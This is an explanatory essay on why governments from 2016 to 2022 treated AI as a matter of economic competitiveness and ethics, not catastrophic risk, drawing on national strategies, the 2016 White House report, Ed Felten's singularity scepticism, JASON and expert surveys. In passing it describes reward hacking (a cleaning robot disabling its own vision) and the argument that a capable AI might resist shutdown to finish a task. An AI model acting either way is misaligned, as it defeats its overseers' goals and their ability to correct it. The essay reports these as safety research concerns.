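# Why governments before 2023 treated AI as a matter of competitiveness and ethics, not catastrophic risk

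## What governments said about AI from 2016 to 2022

Between 2016 and 2022, dozens of governments published national AI strategies, ethical principles for AI, or both. The United States released an AI research and development plan in October 2016, and the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, counts more than 60 countries that have announced AI policies since. Canada launched the first fully funded national strategy in March 2017. Another 18 countries had announced some kind of strategy by November 2018, according to *Building an AI World* (2018), a survey by CIFAR, which runs the Canadian programme.

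Most of these texts dealt with how to lead, or at least keep up, in economic and strategic competition over AI, and how to keep AI fair, private and accountable. Very few treated catastrophe from advanced AI as something for governments to act on, although the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the case for worrying about it to a wide readership in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the extreme case of extinction or permanent ruin. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical or future AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks at least as well as a person, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The systems governments were dealing with in 2018 were much narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia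 of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* calls such systems "technical AI", which shows only limited abilities in learning or reasoning but automates particular tasks very well.

Framing an issue means choosing what kind of problem to treat it as. The policy scholars Martin Rein and Donald Schön described frames as stories about "what needs fixing and how it might be fixed", and the fix matters as much as the problem. If a government treats AI as an industrial opportunity, the economics ministry takes charge and offers grants, visas and tax breaks. Lawyers and ethicists take over if AI is seen as a threat to rights, and they write principles and design audits. Neither group has an obvious reason to ask whether some future system might escape human control.

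### The race

Governments usually started with economic growth when they discussed AI. In 2016 the Obama White House cited a forecast that by 2035 AI could double annual growth in the countries studied, and a year later a British parliamentary group published an estimate that AI could be worth £140 billion to the UK economy by 2034. *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?* (Ulnicane, 2022) includes both figures in its evidence from European and American policy documents, along with the European Commission's 2018 warning that "European industry cannot miss the train". The British government made AI one of four "Grand Challenges" in its Industrial Strategy, areas in which it thought the UK could lead the world.

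China's State Council set a goal of making the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. President Trump titled his February 2019 executive order "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The governments of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, listed inclusive growth first in the AI principles they adopted in May 2019.

Outside analysts used much the same language. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, reviewed 34 national plans. *How different countries view artificial intelligence* opened by calling the quest for AI domination "the space race of our time". A companion piece, *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries*, argued that the belief that dominance was necessary had itself sped up national programmes.

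Ulnicane recounts that governments have tied technology to growth and national rank since technology policy took shape in the 1950s and 1960s, and that the OECD helped spread the idea. In the United States, fear of Soviet space technology led to large public investment in the late 1950s, as did fear of Japan in the 1980s. Since the 1960s, European officials have worried about a technology gap, first with the United States, then with Japan, and more recently with China. Governments that treated AI as a matter of competitiveness in 2017 were therefore following an established approach, with ministries, budgets and advisers already in place to support it.

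### The principles

Governments also addressed AI ethics through expert committees and published principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, who reviewed AI guidelines from around the world in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), noted that national and international bodies had responded to public fears about AI by setting up ad hoc expert committees, often to draft policy documents. The best known is the High-Level Expert Group (HLEG), the 52-member panel that the European Commission appointed in 2018 to write AI ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. Britain created a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. In China, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence issued the Beijing AI Principles in 2019 with the backing of the science ministry. They include "harmony and cooperation". The OECD principles ask for transparency, accountability and respect for human rights. In October 2022 the White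 House science office published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which urged developers to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

Such lists mostly cover the same issues. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 prominent guidelines from governments, companies and researchers, counting an issue only if it was explicitly discussed. Privacy and fairness each appeared in 18 of the 22, accountability in 17, and "safety, cybersecurity", treated as a single item, in 16. Only eight dealt with military use, dual use or an arms race. The sample included four documents with government backing: the EU guidelines, the 2016 White House report, the Beijing principles and the OECD's. In the table in the paper's 2019 preprint, all four are marked as covering fairness, accountability, transparency and safety.

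He argues that these items are popular because engineers can build technical fixes for them. A company can measure whether its hiring software favours men and then adjust it.

### What the studies of national strategies found

Scholars have studied the national strategies several times, using different methods. Ulnicane analysed 49 documents from the EU and the US, published between 2016 and 2018 by governments, international organisations, consultancies and think tanks. She looked for two frames she had defined in advance, economic growth and "societal challenges" such as health, climate change and poverty. She found both, often in the same document, with almost no discussion of whether they were compatible.

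Her second frame concerns the good that AI might do rather than the harm, so it differs somewhat from the ethics frame. But it reinforces her first frame, because a government that expects AI both to raise growth and to help cure disease has two reasons to hurry.

*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) examines how 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany made their case, rather than which policies they supported. The four governments made much the same argument: AI is inevitable, it will upend society, other countries are competing hard, and national leaders must therefore step in. Chinese planners wrote that AI would "profoundly change human society and life and change the world".

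Governments wrote that AI would cause an upheaval, but they focused on the opportunities it would bring and the danger of falling behind other countries. At least judging by their writing, then, they didn't think AI was unimportant, so that can't explain why they ignored catastrophic risk.

*Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) is the fullest and newest study of what governments said they feared. It covers 22 strategies from 21 European countries, published between September 2017 and February 2020 and totalling 1,068 pages. The researchers coded the narratives by hand, then checked the emotional tone with software that scores sentences as positive, negative or neutral. Most sentences were neutral or positive, with a smaller and recurring share of warnings.

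Finnish officials warned of a "threat of large-scale unemployment". The Belgians worried about recruiting tools that favour men for technical jobs, and the Dutch about privacy. Several governments feared being left behind in what the Czech strategy called a "global race for technological dominance". Bucher and colleagues give no example of a government fearing loss of control of advanced AI. They say in their introduction that policy documents appeal to concepts such as superintelligence, but they cite Bostrom's book rather than any strategy.

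One of the three researchers also sat on three national drafting committees over six months, and the team conducted three interviews with policy experts who had helped to write strategies. One adviser recalled media "hysteria" about AI that had become close to unbearable, and the researchers concluded that drafters wanted to calm the public as well as to rouse it. Three interviews are limited evidence, but the remark suggests that at least some drafters knew about the more alarming talk and regarded it as a problem of public mood.

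Other text analyses found the same priorities. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) reports economic competitiveness as an objective in 95% of the national strategies it covers and scientific leadership in 90%. Ethical or responsible AI was also a common objective, but governments tended to describe it in less detail. The pattern extended beyond rich countries and continued after 2022. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of African national strategies, found that development came first in all of them. Nigeria, for example, linked AI to its hopes of a trillion-dollar economy. Attention to safety was uneven and centred on near-term risks.

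Neither Ulnicane nor Bareis and Katzenbach counted mentions of catastrophic risk or AGI, and Bucher and colleagues report no such count. Ulnicane also deliberately left aside how the documents she studied handled jobs, security and risks. Bareis and Katzenbach give the "apparently always imminent advent of 'general AI'" as an example of a myth, though in their usage a myth need not be false.

Hagendorff looked for what AI ethics guidelines left out, and wrote in his preprint that none of them discussed a malevolent AGI or existential threats. In the published version he kept the finding about AGI but called the omission justifiable because the technology was "purely speculative". The finding is too strong, because his sample includes the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers drew up at a 2017 conference in California and which name catastrophic and existential risks. It also includes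 the OpenAI Charter, which is about AGI, and the 2016 White House report, which has a passage on AGI.

Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, examined official texts from 11 countries, the EU and other international bodies and reported that none of the AI laws used the term AGI. However, most of those texts date from after 2022, and the absence of the term is weak evidence that lawmakers were unconcerned about AGI. The EU's AI Act, for instance, regulates "general-purpose AI models", and a search for "AGI" would miss those rules.

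Governments appear to have said almost nothing about catastrophic AI risk before 2023. This impression is well supported, because researchers who listed the aims and fears in government texts came up with similar lists. But it isn't a measurement, so it shouldn't be stated as a percentage.

### Trust as a selling point

Ulnicane found that policy documents generally associated regulation with a burden on innovation. The exception was the European Commission, which in 2018 presented a solid ethical and regulatory framework as a precondition for European success in AI and as what would set Europe apart from its competitors.

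The argument was that trust would increase adoption. People will not use a medical or banking system they suspect of cheating them, and firms will not buy what their customers refuse to use. A region known for fair products should therefore see faster uptake at home and more sales abroad, much as a reputation for safety helps sell cars. The German government made the comparison with manufacturing almost explicit. It wanted "AI made in Germany" to become a globally recognised quality mark, and printed the phrase under its strategy's logo.

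The US government took a similar position. President Trump's December 2020 executive order on the government's own use of AI stated that "ongoing adoption and acceptance of AI will depend significantly on public trust". In the order, trust was valuable because it would let agencies deploy more AI.

The idea carried over from principles to law. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it said a main aim was to give people the confidence to embrace AI and to encourage businesses to develop it. The proposal also protected the public by banning some uses outright, including social scoring by governments. Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm therefore go too far in The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment* (2023) when they conclude that the Act was a measure to enable AI rather than to protect the public from it. But they are right that the Commission saw no conflict between regulating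 AI and spreading it.

Governments could present ethics as a competitive advantage when a developer could fix a harm without giving up the product. A biased hiring tool, for example, can be made fairer, and the fairer version may sell better. Catastrophic risk was harder to present this way. If the danger lies in building ever more capable systems, the remedy might be to build them more slowly, or not to build some of them at all, and no government could advertise that as an advantage in a race. This suggests why a concern that fit neither the competitiveness frame nor the ethics frame had trouble getting governments' attention, though it is an inference from the two frames and does not show what any official was thinking.

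### The exceptions

The silence was not total.

- The White House report of October 2016 took up AGI, if only to conclude that long-term worries about it should have little effect on current policy.
- California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in a 2018 resolution.
- The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines kept a brief reference to long-term concerns.
- In its National AI Strategy of 2021 the British government wrote that it took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI, meaning AGI whose goals conflict with human ones, seriously.

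None of the four placed a binding duty on anyone building AI. But they show that the subject had reached officials, so ignorance alone cannot explain how governments treated AI.

### The explanations on offer

People who were involved, and people who have studied the period since, give quite different reasons for the choice:

- Officials believed that advanced AI was decades away, if it was coming at all.
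- Governments took advice from AI researchers, many of whom thought the danger far-fetched.
- Companies promoted voluntary ethics in order to hold off binding law.
- Researchers and campaigners on bias, privacy and other present harms won the contest for attention.
- No ministry had catastrophic AI risk in its remit, so no official had the job of raising it.
- Civil servants work with evidence and policy levers, and this risk offered little of either.
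- Politicians and officials feared that they would sound like science fiction.
- Those most worried about catastrophe were themselves wary of bringing governments in.
- Voters did not care enough about AI to make anyone act.

These obstacles can combine. An official who privately took the risk seriously might still have had no remit to pursue it, no policy to propose and good reason to expect ridicule. In that case, removing any one obstacle would have changed nothing.

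## Official beliefs about when advanced AI would arrive

The simplest explanation for the neglect is that officials thought AGI was far off. A government that expects a danger in the second half of the century, if at all, has little reason to write rules for it now, especially when some judges already use apparently biased software to decide who gets bail. This explanation requires only that officials asked experts when AGI would arrive and set their priorities by the answer, not that lobbyists swayed them or that they feared ridicule.

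The best evidence for this view is the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Obama White House released in October 2016 after five public workshops and 161 written responses from the public. Few governments explained why they were leaving AGI aside, but this report does so in about a page.

### The argument of the 2016 White House report

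The council's technology committee reasoned as follows:

1. AGI will not arrive for at least decades.
2. The right policies for the near to medium term are almost the same whether or not the fears about superintelligence are justified.
3. The best way to build capacity for the distant risks is to tackle the risks already visible, while funding some research on the distant ones.
4. So the distant risks should have little effect on current policy.

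The committee had reason to expect a long wait. Researchers had tried for decades to build general systems by expanding narrow ones, with little success. The AI pioneer Herb Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took 40. The committee also cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put AGI no more than 20 years away. Given this record, it was reasonable to doubt new predictions that AGI was near.

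But the National Science and Technology Council also cited a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. This is hard to reconcile with the cover letter, in which two senior White House officials called it "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by 2036. A researcher who gave even odds for 2040 could agree with them only by placing nearly all of that probability in the last four years. The council called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, and noted that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than a coin flip. That record is an equally good reason to distrust the 2040 date and the officials' "very unlikely".

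The claim about policies matters more, because if the right policies are the same either way, the date hardly matters. That claim was easier to defend in 2016 than it is now. No system of the time was likely to escape anyone's control, so safety inspectors would have had little to check. The committee also wanted early warning, so it recommended that officials track milestones on the way to AGI and report on them to senior leaders, that the government watch progress in other countries, and that companies keep the government informed of their own progress. President Obama similarly told *Wired* that people would be able to see AGI coming.

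Still, some policies make sense mainly if the fears have some basis. One is monitoring large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. A government could require developers to give advance notice of any run above a set amount of computing power and to test the resulting model for dangerous abilities. Officials would then know about the most capable systems before their release, though the rule would do little for a job applicant unfairly rejected by a small hiring program. Other examples are requiring licences for the largest runs and giving governments the legal power to stop one.

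The committee warned that competition might make AI laboratories more secretive, which would make progress harder to follow. Yet it asked only that industry "should work with government" and did not propose a duty to report. British politicians were still arguing over this gap years later. In a House of Lords debate on superintelligence, excerpted in lovkush's *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, one speaker pointed out that the government's AI Security Institute could test models only if companies agreed, and wanted ministers to consider compelling companies to open their models to testing.

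Waiting for milestones also works only if someone recognises them. Researchers at the 2016 workshops suggested several, including a single method that could do jobs that had previously needed many, and transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to others. The National Science and Technology Council's example was a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could use that knowledge to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Large language models now do this routinely, and by 2020 they were already answering questions, writing prose and producing computer code from a description. By the committee's own criteria, that was a time to reconsider when advanced AI might arrive.

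The idea that work on present risks prepares governments for later ones has better support. The committee quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose running example is a cleaning robot. If engineers reward the robot for finding no mess, it might disable its own vision. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the same fault in a much more capable system could be far more serious. In its submission to the White House, Bostrom's institute at Oxford listed reward hacking among the most promising research topics for long-term concerns. The submission appears in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligence. So officials who didn't worry about catastrophe wanted some of the same research as people who did.

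The overlap is limited, since privacy rules don't show anyone how to control a superintelligence. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told one workshop that the best protection against unforeseen outcomes was to test extensively, listing the bad things that could happen and then ruling them out. Andrew Critch of MIRI argued in his submission that a try-it-and-see approach would be wrong for superintelligent machines, and that researchers needed a theory for reasoning about such a machine before they ran it, even in tests.

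Even if accepted in full, the argument supports only a modest conclusion. The committee wrote that fears about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy", but ended the same paragraph by saying only that they should not be "the main driver". It also acknowledged that "prudence dictates some attention". A concern can be far from the main driver of policy and still deserve an office and a budget.

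This is probably why MIRI, which had more reason than most to be disappointed, called the result "very promising". The press reported a shorter version. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* reported that general AI was decades away and that worries about it should have little impact, but didn't mention the milestones.

### Hibbard's objection

Bill Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected that the White House had badly misjudged the scale of the change AI would bring. Its report had noted that many people compared AI's promise with that of mobile computing. Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, thought AI should instead be compared with the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain.

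Hibbard proposed that the public have a right to know the purpose and workings of all advanced AI systems. He also wanted the government to try to "detect and analyze all powerful AI systems", as it already did with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. These proposals are a counterexample to the claim that the right policies would be the same either way, and the White House had them within seven weeks of publication. Hibbard gave no date for human-level AI, so he didn't refute the committee's timeline. He argued that the stakes were high enough to start finding out who was building what, however long human-level AI took to arrive.

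Hibbard also suspected that the White House staff knew they were understating AI's impact and did so "to avoid alarming the public". If he was right, long timelines were partly a cover story, and the government's approach to AI needs another explanation. But he offered no evidence, and the later writing of one of the people in charge suggests he was wrong.

### Ed Felten's case against the singularity

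Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, was deputy US chief technology officer in 2016 and co-chaired the subcommittee that developed the report. In January 2018, after leaving government, he began a series of posts on the Princeton CITP blog with *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. The singularity is a hypothetical moment when machine intelligence rapidly advances far beyond human intelligence. "Like many computer scientists, I'm a Singularity skeptic," he wrote.

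Felten mainly disputed an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and that the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Felten replied in his second Princeton CITP post with an example from chess. Chess players' skill is usually measured by Elo rating, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should take 64% of the points in their games. Although computers became exponentially faster for more than 30 years and chess algorithms improved at a similar pace, the ratings of the best programs rose in almost a straight line.

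Designing machines might be like this too. If intelligence improves at a rate proportional to the intelligence already reached, then *dI/dt = kI*, and intelligence grows exponentially. Felten supposed instead that returns diminish, so that the rate is proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence, or *dI/dt = k* log *I*. Over a time *T*, intelligence then grows roughly as *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than linear growth, so there is no explosion. Felten found this "very plausible", though he did not claim to know that machine design works this way, and he thought that people who predicted an explosion had the burden of showing otherwise.

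Readers objected that the straight line depended on the choice of scale. In *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that exponentiating every Elo rating would give a scale that predicts results just as well, and that chess programs had improved exponentially on that scale. He preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI. This is a rather weak defence of a choice the whole example depends on. He added that chess programs would soon stop improving, because perfect play probably corresponds to a rating of about 3600 and the best programs were already at 3400 to 3500. But chess has a best possible move in every position, and it isn't obvious that scientific research or military planning has a ceiling so close to what people can already do.

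Felten used a different model in *Singularity Skepticism 4* for tasks such as recognising faces. In his model, AI adds nothing while it makes more errors than people do, adds a great deal soon after it overtakes them, and then adds little more as its errors approach zero. One reader asked whether such a sudden step, repeated across most fields, wasn't exactly what people meant by a singularity. In an earlier comment on the first Princeton CITP post, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had challenged the claim that almost nothing grows faster than exponentially. He pointed out that human population once grew at 0.001% a year, then at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%.

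More importantly, none of this shows when AGI will arrive or whether it will be safe. In chess, for example, steady gains of about 50 Elo points a year were enough to take programs past every human player. No human has reached a rating of 2900, so a program rated 3400 is about 500 points ahead and should score about 95% against the best players, if human and computer ratings are comparable. Machines that improved at the same steady pace in every other field would also surpass human ability, without an intelligence explosion. The White House report had noted in a footnote that machine intelligence might keep rising gradually after passing the human level.

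The posts are, however, valuable as evidence of motive. Felten no longer had to speak for the government or calm the public, but he still argued the sceptical case in detail and answered his critics. At least one of the officials responsible for the 2016 report therefore probably believed its claims. The sceptical position was also a serious one, and it has lasted. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that predictions of runaway self-improvement rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth.

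Measurements since then have partly supported each side. Neil Thompson and colleagues reported in 2022 that exponential improvements in hardware had produced only linear gains in Go, protein folding and weather prediction, as in chess. The evaluation group METR, however, found in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Felten's point about scales also applies here, since the logarithm of task length would show a straight line. But task length is a natural measure for an employer or a government to care about, and by that measure progress has been exponential.

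### What later advisers wrote about dates

American advisers kept to the 2016 view for several years. The White House repeated its 20-year judgement in a December 2016 report on automation. CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military, wrote in 2020 that true AGI was "at best, decades off" and might never come.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up to advise on AI and national security, wrote in a January 2021 draft of its final report that breakthroughs towards more general AI were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". Two pages earlier, it had written that forecasting AI is difficult, and that five years before, few people would have predicted systems whose writing was almost indistinguishable from a person's. The commissioners kept that observation in the published version, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*. Although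 they had recently seen AI advance faster than experts expected, they did not explain in the draft why their own forecast of decades should be more reliable.

British parliamentarians treated the arrival of advanced AI more as a distraction than as a forecasting problem. In *AI in the UK* (2018), a House of Lords committee appointed to consider AI's economic, ethical and social implications wrote that it had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Within days, a British think tank, the Entrepreneurs Network, quoted the passage in a blog post, *Artificial Intelligence?*, and criticised the committee for leaving superintelligence out. The committee's chairman saw a unique opportunity for the country to lead on ethical AI, according to UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018).

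The evidence from continental Europe is thinner. The website of the German labour ministry's think tank carries an essay by BRIE, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. The essay raises the question of whether AGI is foreseeable or "a possibility only in the distant future, if it is possible at all". Its publication there does not show what German officials believed.

The habit continued after 2023. In February 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Ranger told the House of Lords that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He then moved straight on to the "global battle" that British AI companies faced. Even on those dates, AGI was 14 to 19 years away, well within the working life of most civil servants.

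### Whether a distant date is enough

Governments do act on problems that are decades away, so a long timeline alone does not keep an issue off the agenda. Britain passed a law in 2008 that set a target for greenhouse gas emissions in 2050. The trustees of America's Social Security system publish projections for the next 75 years.

Governments had firmer evidence about climate and pensions than about AGI. Scientists could measure emissions and warming in 2008, and the pensioners of 2050 are already alive and can be counted. Experts disagreed about whether AGI would arrive in 2030 or in several centuries, and about whether it would be dangerous at all. This uncertainty seems more likely to have held officials back than how far away AGI seemed.

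Yet officials were willing to act despite uncertainty when AI promised something they wanted. The White House thought AGI too remote to affect policy, but cited a forecast of AI's effect on growth in 2035. NSCAI concluded that the United States "should not shy away" from working to achieve breakthroughs that were decades away and not guaranteed. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, its leaders, Schmidt and Work, admitted that much remained to be learned about AI, but urged big decisions at once to speed up innovation. Officials treated a distant and doubtful prospect as a reason to invest, so the date alone doesn't explain why they didn't also treat it as a reason for precaution.

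Expecting AGI sooner does not reliably make officials worry about catastrophe. By August 2026, steady progress had fed forecasts of AGI in the near to medium term, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. But the White House had left AGI out of its AI Action Plan a year earlier, and *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), also from CNAS, praised the omission. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, did take AGI seriously as a goal in 2024, calling for a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" it, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025).

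## AI researchers' scepticism and its weight in official advice

In a 2016 passage that MIRI reproduced, the White House agreed with what it called the "current consensus of the private-sector expert community" on when AGI might arrive, rather than making its own estimate. So perhaps governments neglected catastrophic risk because the scientists they trusted saw little to worry about.

People usually want governments to follow expert advice. Few ministers could judge whether a neural network might one day escape human control. The people who built neural networks seemed able to, and several of the most eminent thought the idea far-fetched. An official who drafted a policy on superintelligence in 2017 would have sided with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk against the field's own professional societies.

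### From a Stanford panel to the Pentagon

A sceptical sentence from a university panel appeared in advice for the US military within four months. The panel was part of AI100, a Stanford project meant to reassess AI every five years for a century. Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft Research's laboratory in Redmond, conceived the project and endowed it with his wife, according to GeekWire. In its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the panel of 17 experts wrote that it had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel added that nobody had built machines with long-term goals of their own, and that nobody was likely to in the near future.

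The project's standing committee had asked the panel about daily life in a typical North American city up to 2030, and had left out military uses. Within those limits, the sentence was a modest claim. Elsewhere the panel went further, writing that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible".

The sentence reappeared in January 2017 in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the Pentagon by JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. JASON wrote that to most computer scientists the claimed existential threats from AI "seem at best uninformed". To support this, it quoted the Stanford panel rather than a survey of computer scientists, and called the panel's work a consensus effort by a broad set of prominent researchers.

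The quotation did not support that conclusion, because the panel had said that AI was not an *imminent* threat, and most of the people who feared superintelligence agreed. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two of them said they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted research to start early because they thought it would take several decades. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* reported that the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute to work on existential risks, agreed with JASON that such threats were unlikely in the near term. The article's headline left out that time limit. The Federation of American Scientists, summarising the JASON study, had already told its readers that sentient machines "may be permanently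 in the realm of fiction".

Steven Aftergood, who first reported on the JASON study, told Motherboard that such studies do not set policy but are often influential, and serve Pentagon officials as a "reality check". No official has said that the Stanford panel changed their mind, and the best evidence of its influence comes from its organisers, who had some reason to overstate it. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, Grosz and Stone (2018) wrote that the panel's report had helped shape the White House workshops of 2016 and the reports that followed. The workshops began months before the panel published, so any influence on them must have come through drafts or through the people involved. Grosz and Stone also recalled that Finland's prime minister invited Stone to speak in February 2017, when the prime minister announced the country's AI strategy.

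The JASON scientists were more sceptical about AGI than the Pentagon office that commissioned them. The office had written that "we must develop the science base" for AGI, and asked whether the necessary breakthroughs had happened. "Generally speaking, no," the scientists replied, and they advised the department to keep its AGI research modest. The office also asked about a 2015 open letter on AI that Hawking and Musk had signed, and whether anyone could verify that such systems would do what people wanted. The scientists dismissed the fear surrounding this problem but conceded much of the technical problem itself, answering that verification was "at present, immature".

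The professional societies told the White House much the same in 2016, in submissions that MIRI excerpted. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's oldest scientific society, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligent AI as Bostrom described it. The AI group of the ACM, the main American computing society, wrote that most experts thought such systems were decades away and might never come. But AAAI also wanted the government to fund a discipline of AI safety engineering, and suggested that officials consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them. Officials who ignored loss of control altogether were not following AAAI's advice.

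### Why the sceptics were sceptical

Sceptical researchers mainly argued that a machine's success at one task was weak evidence that it would soon manage another. Grosz and Stone pointed out that driving and folding laundry need very different algorithms. People assume that a machine that can drive is close to folding laundry because a person who can drive can also learn to fold laundry. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist on the Stanford panel, similarly argued in a 2017 essay that a program could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in the park" without any understanding of what shape a Frisbee is.

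The history of the field gave this argument considerable support. JASON recalled that a 1997 *New York Times* article had said a computer's victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing". Google's AlphaGo won in 2016 by combining neural networks with massive search and trial-and-error learning, but it could do nothing except play Go. A specialised program had also won at chess, so two tasks that seemed to require general intelligence had turned out not to.

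Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that evolution gave people the urge to dominate others, and that an intelligent machine would have no such urge unless someone built it in. Andrew Ng, who was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu in 2015, said that year that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He thought the discussion was premature, since one cannot do much useful safety engineering on a machine that nobody knows how to design.

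Researchers also worried that fear of AI could do harm. AI research had declined for a decade after an early kind of neural network disappointed people in the 1960s, and older researchers had seen enthusiasm collapse more than once. The ACM group warned of another backlash, and the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence panel thought that suspicion might drive AI development underground, where safety work would be harder. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI and another member of the panel, also saw lives at stake. He told Inverse that he thought preventable medical error was the third-leading cause of death in American hospitals, and he hoped AI would end it.

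These are serious arguments. The one about narrow systems described the AI of 2016 accurately but was a poor guide to the next decade. The JASON scientists came close to seeing why. They printed a picture of a street musician and wrote that no machine could yet discuss whether a passer-by would put money in his bag, but that a neural network plausibly might with enough data. Models trained on images and text now answer such questions routinely, and also write code and prove theorems. The computer victory at Go showed how narrow AI was, but it also showed how badly AI's builders could misjudge its progress. According to CNA, most AI experts had expected a computer to need another 15 to 20 years to win.

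A well-known reply to LeCun's argument is that a machine needs no lust for power to be dangerous. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the machine off, so a capable system might resist its operators to finish an innocent task. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by Dafoe and Russell, argued that studying AI's risks does not mean ignoring its benefits, just as engineers who study nuclear meltdowns are not ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity. It also recalled that Lord Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

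### What researchers said when someone asked them

JASON and AAAI both wrote about what "most" researchers believed, but Etzioni tried to measure it. In March 2016 AAAI sent his one-question survey to 193 of its fellows, and 80 replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. He asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence". None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% said never.

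Etzioni presented this in *MIT Technology Review* as proof that experts did not think superintelligence was a threat to humanity, but he had not asked them whether it was. Dafoe and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, pointed out that the headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and he was one of the most prominent people warning about the danger.

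Other surveys did ask about harm. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013, including the 100 most cited authors in AI and people at conferences on AGI. In 2018, Katja Grace and colleagues published a survey of researchers who had presented work at the two leading machine learning conferences. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing in 2022.

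| Survey | Replies | Even odds of human-level AI | Answers about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 | 2040 (median) | 18% average probability of an existential catastrophe if it arrives |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 of 193 | Not asked | Not asked |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 | 2061 | 5% median probability of an outcome as bad as extinction |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 of about 4,300 | 2059 | 5% median probability of an outcome as bad as extinction |
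| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 480 | Not asked | 36% thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 of about 20,000 | 2047 | Half put extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or more |

The definitions of human-level AI differ, so the dates are only roughly comparable. Still, the answers about catastrophe are hard to reconcile with "at best uninformed", because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may well be an optimist but does not think the people who worry about it are talking nonsense.

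None of these surveys is very good, though. Fewer than a third of the people Müller and Bostrom asked replied, and *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) notes that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had helped to run. Dafoe and Russell preferred to cite the answers from the 100 most-cited authors. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly, but only 29 had replied, so that majority may have been 15 people.

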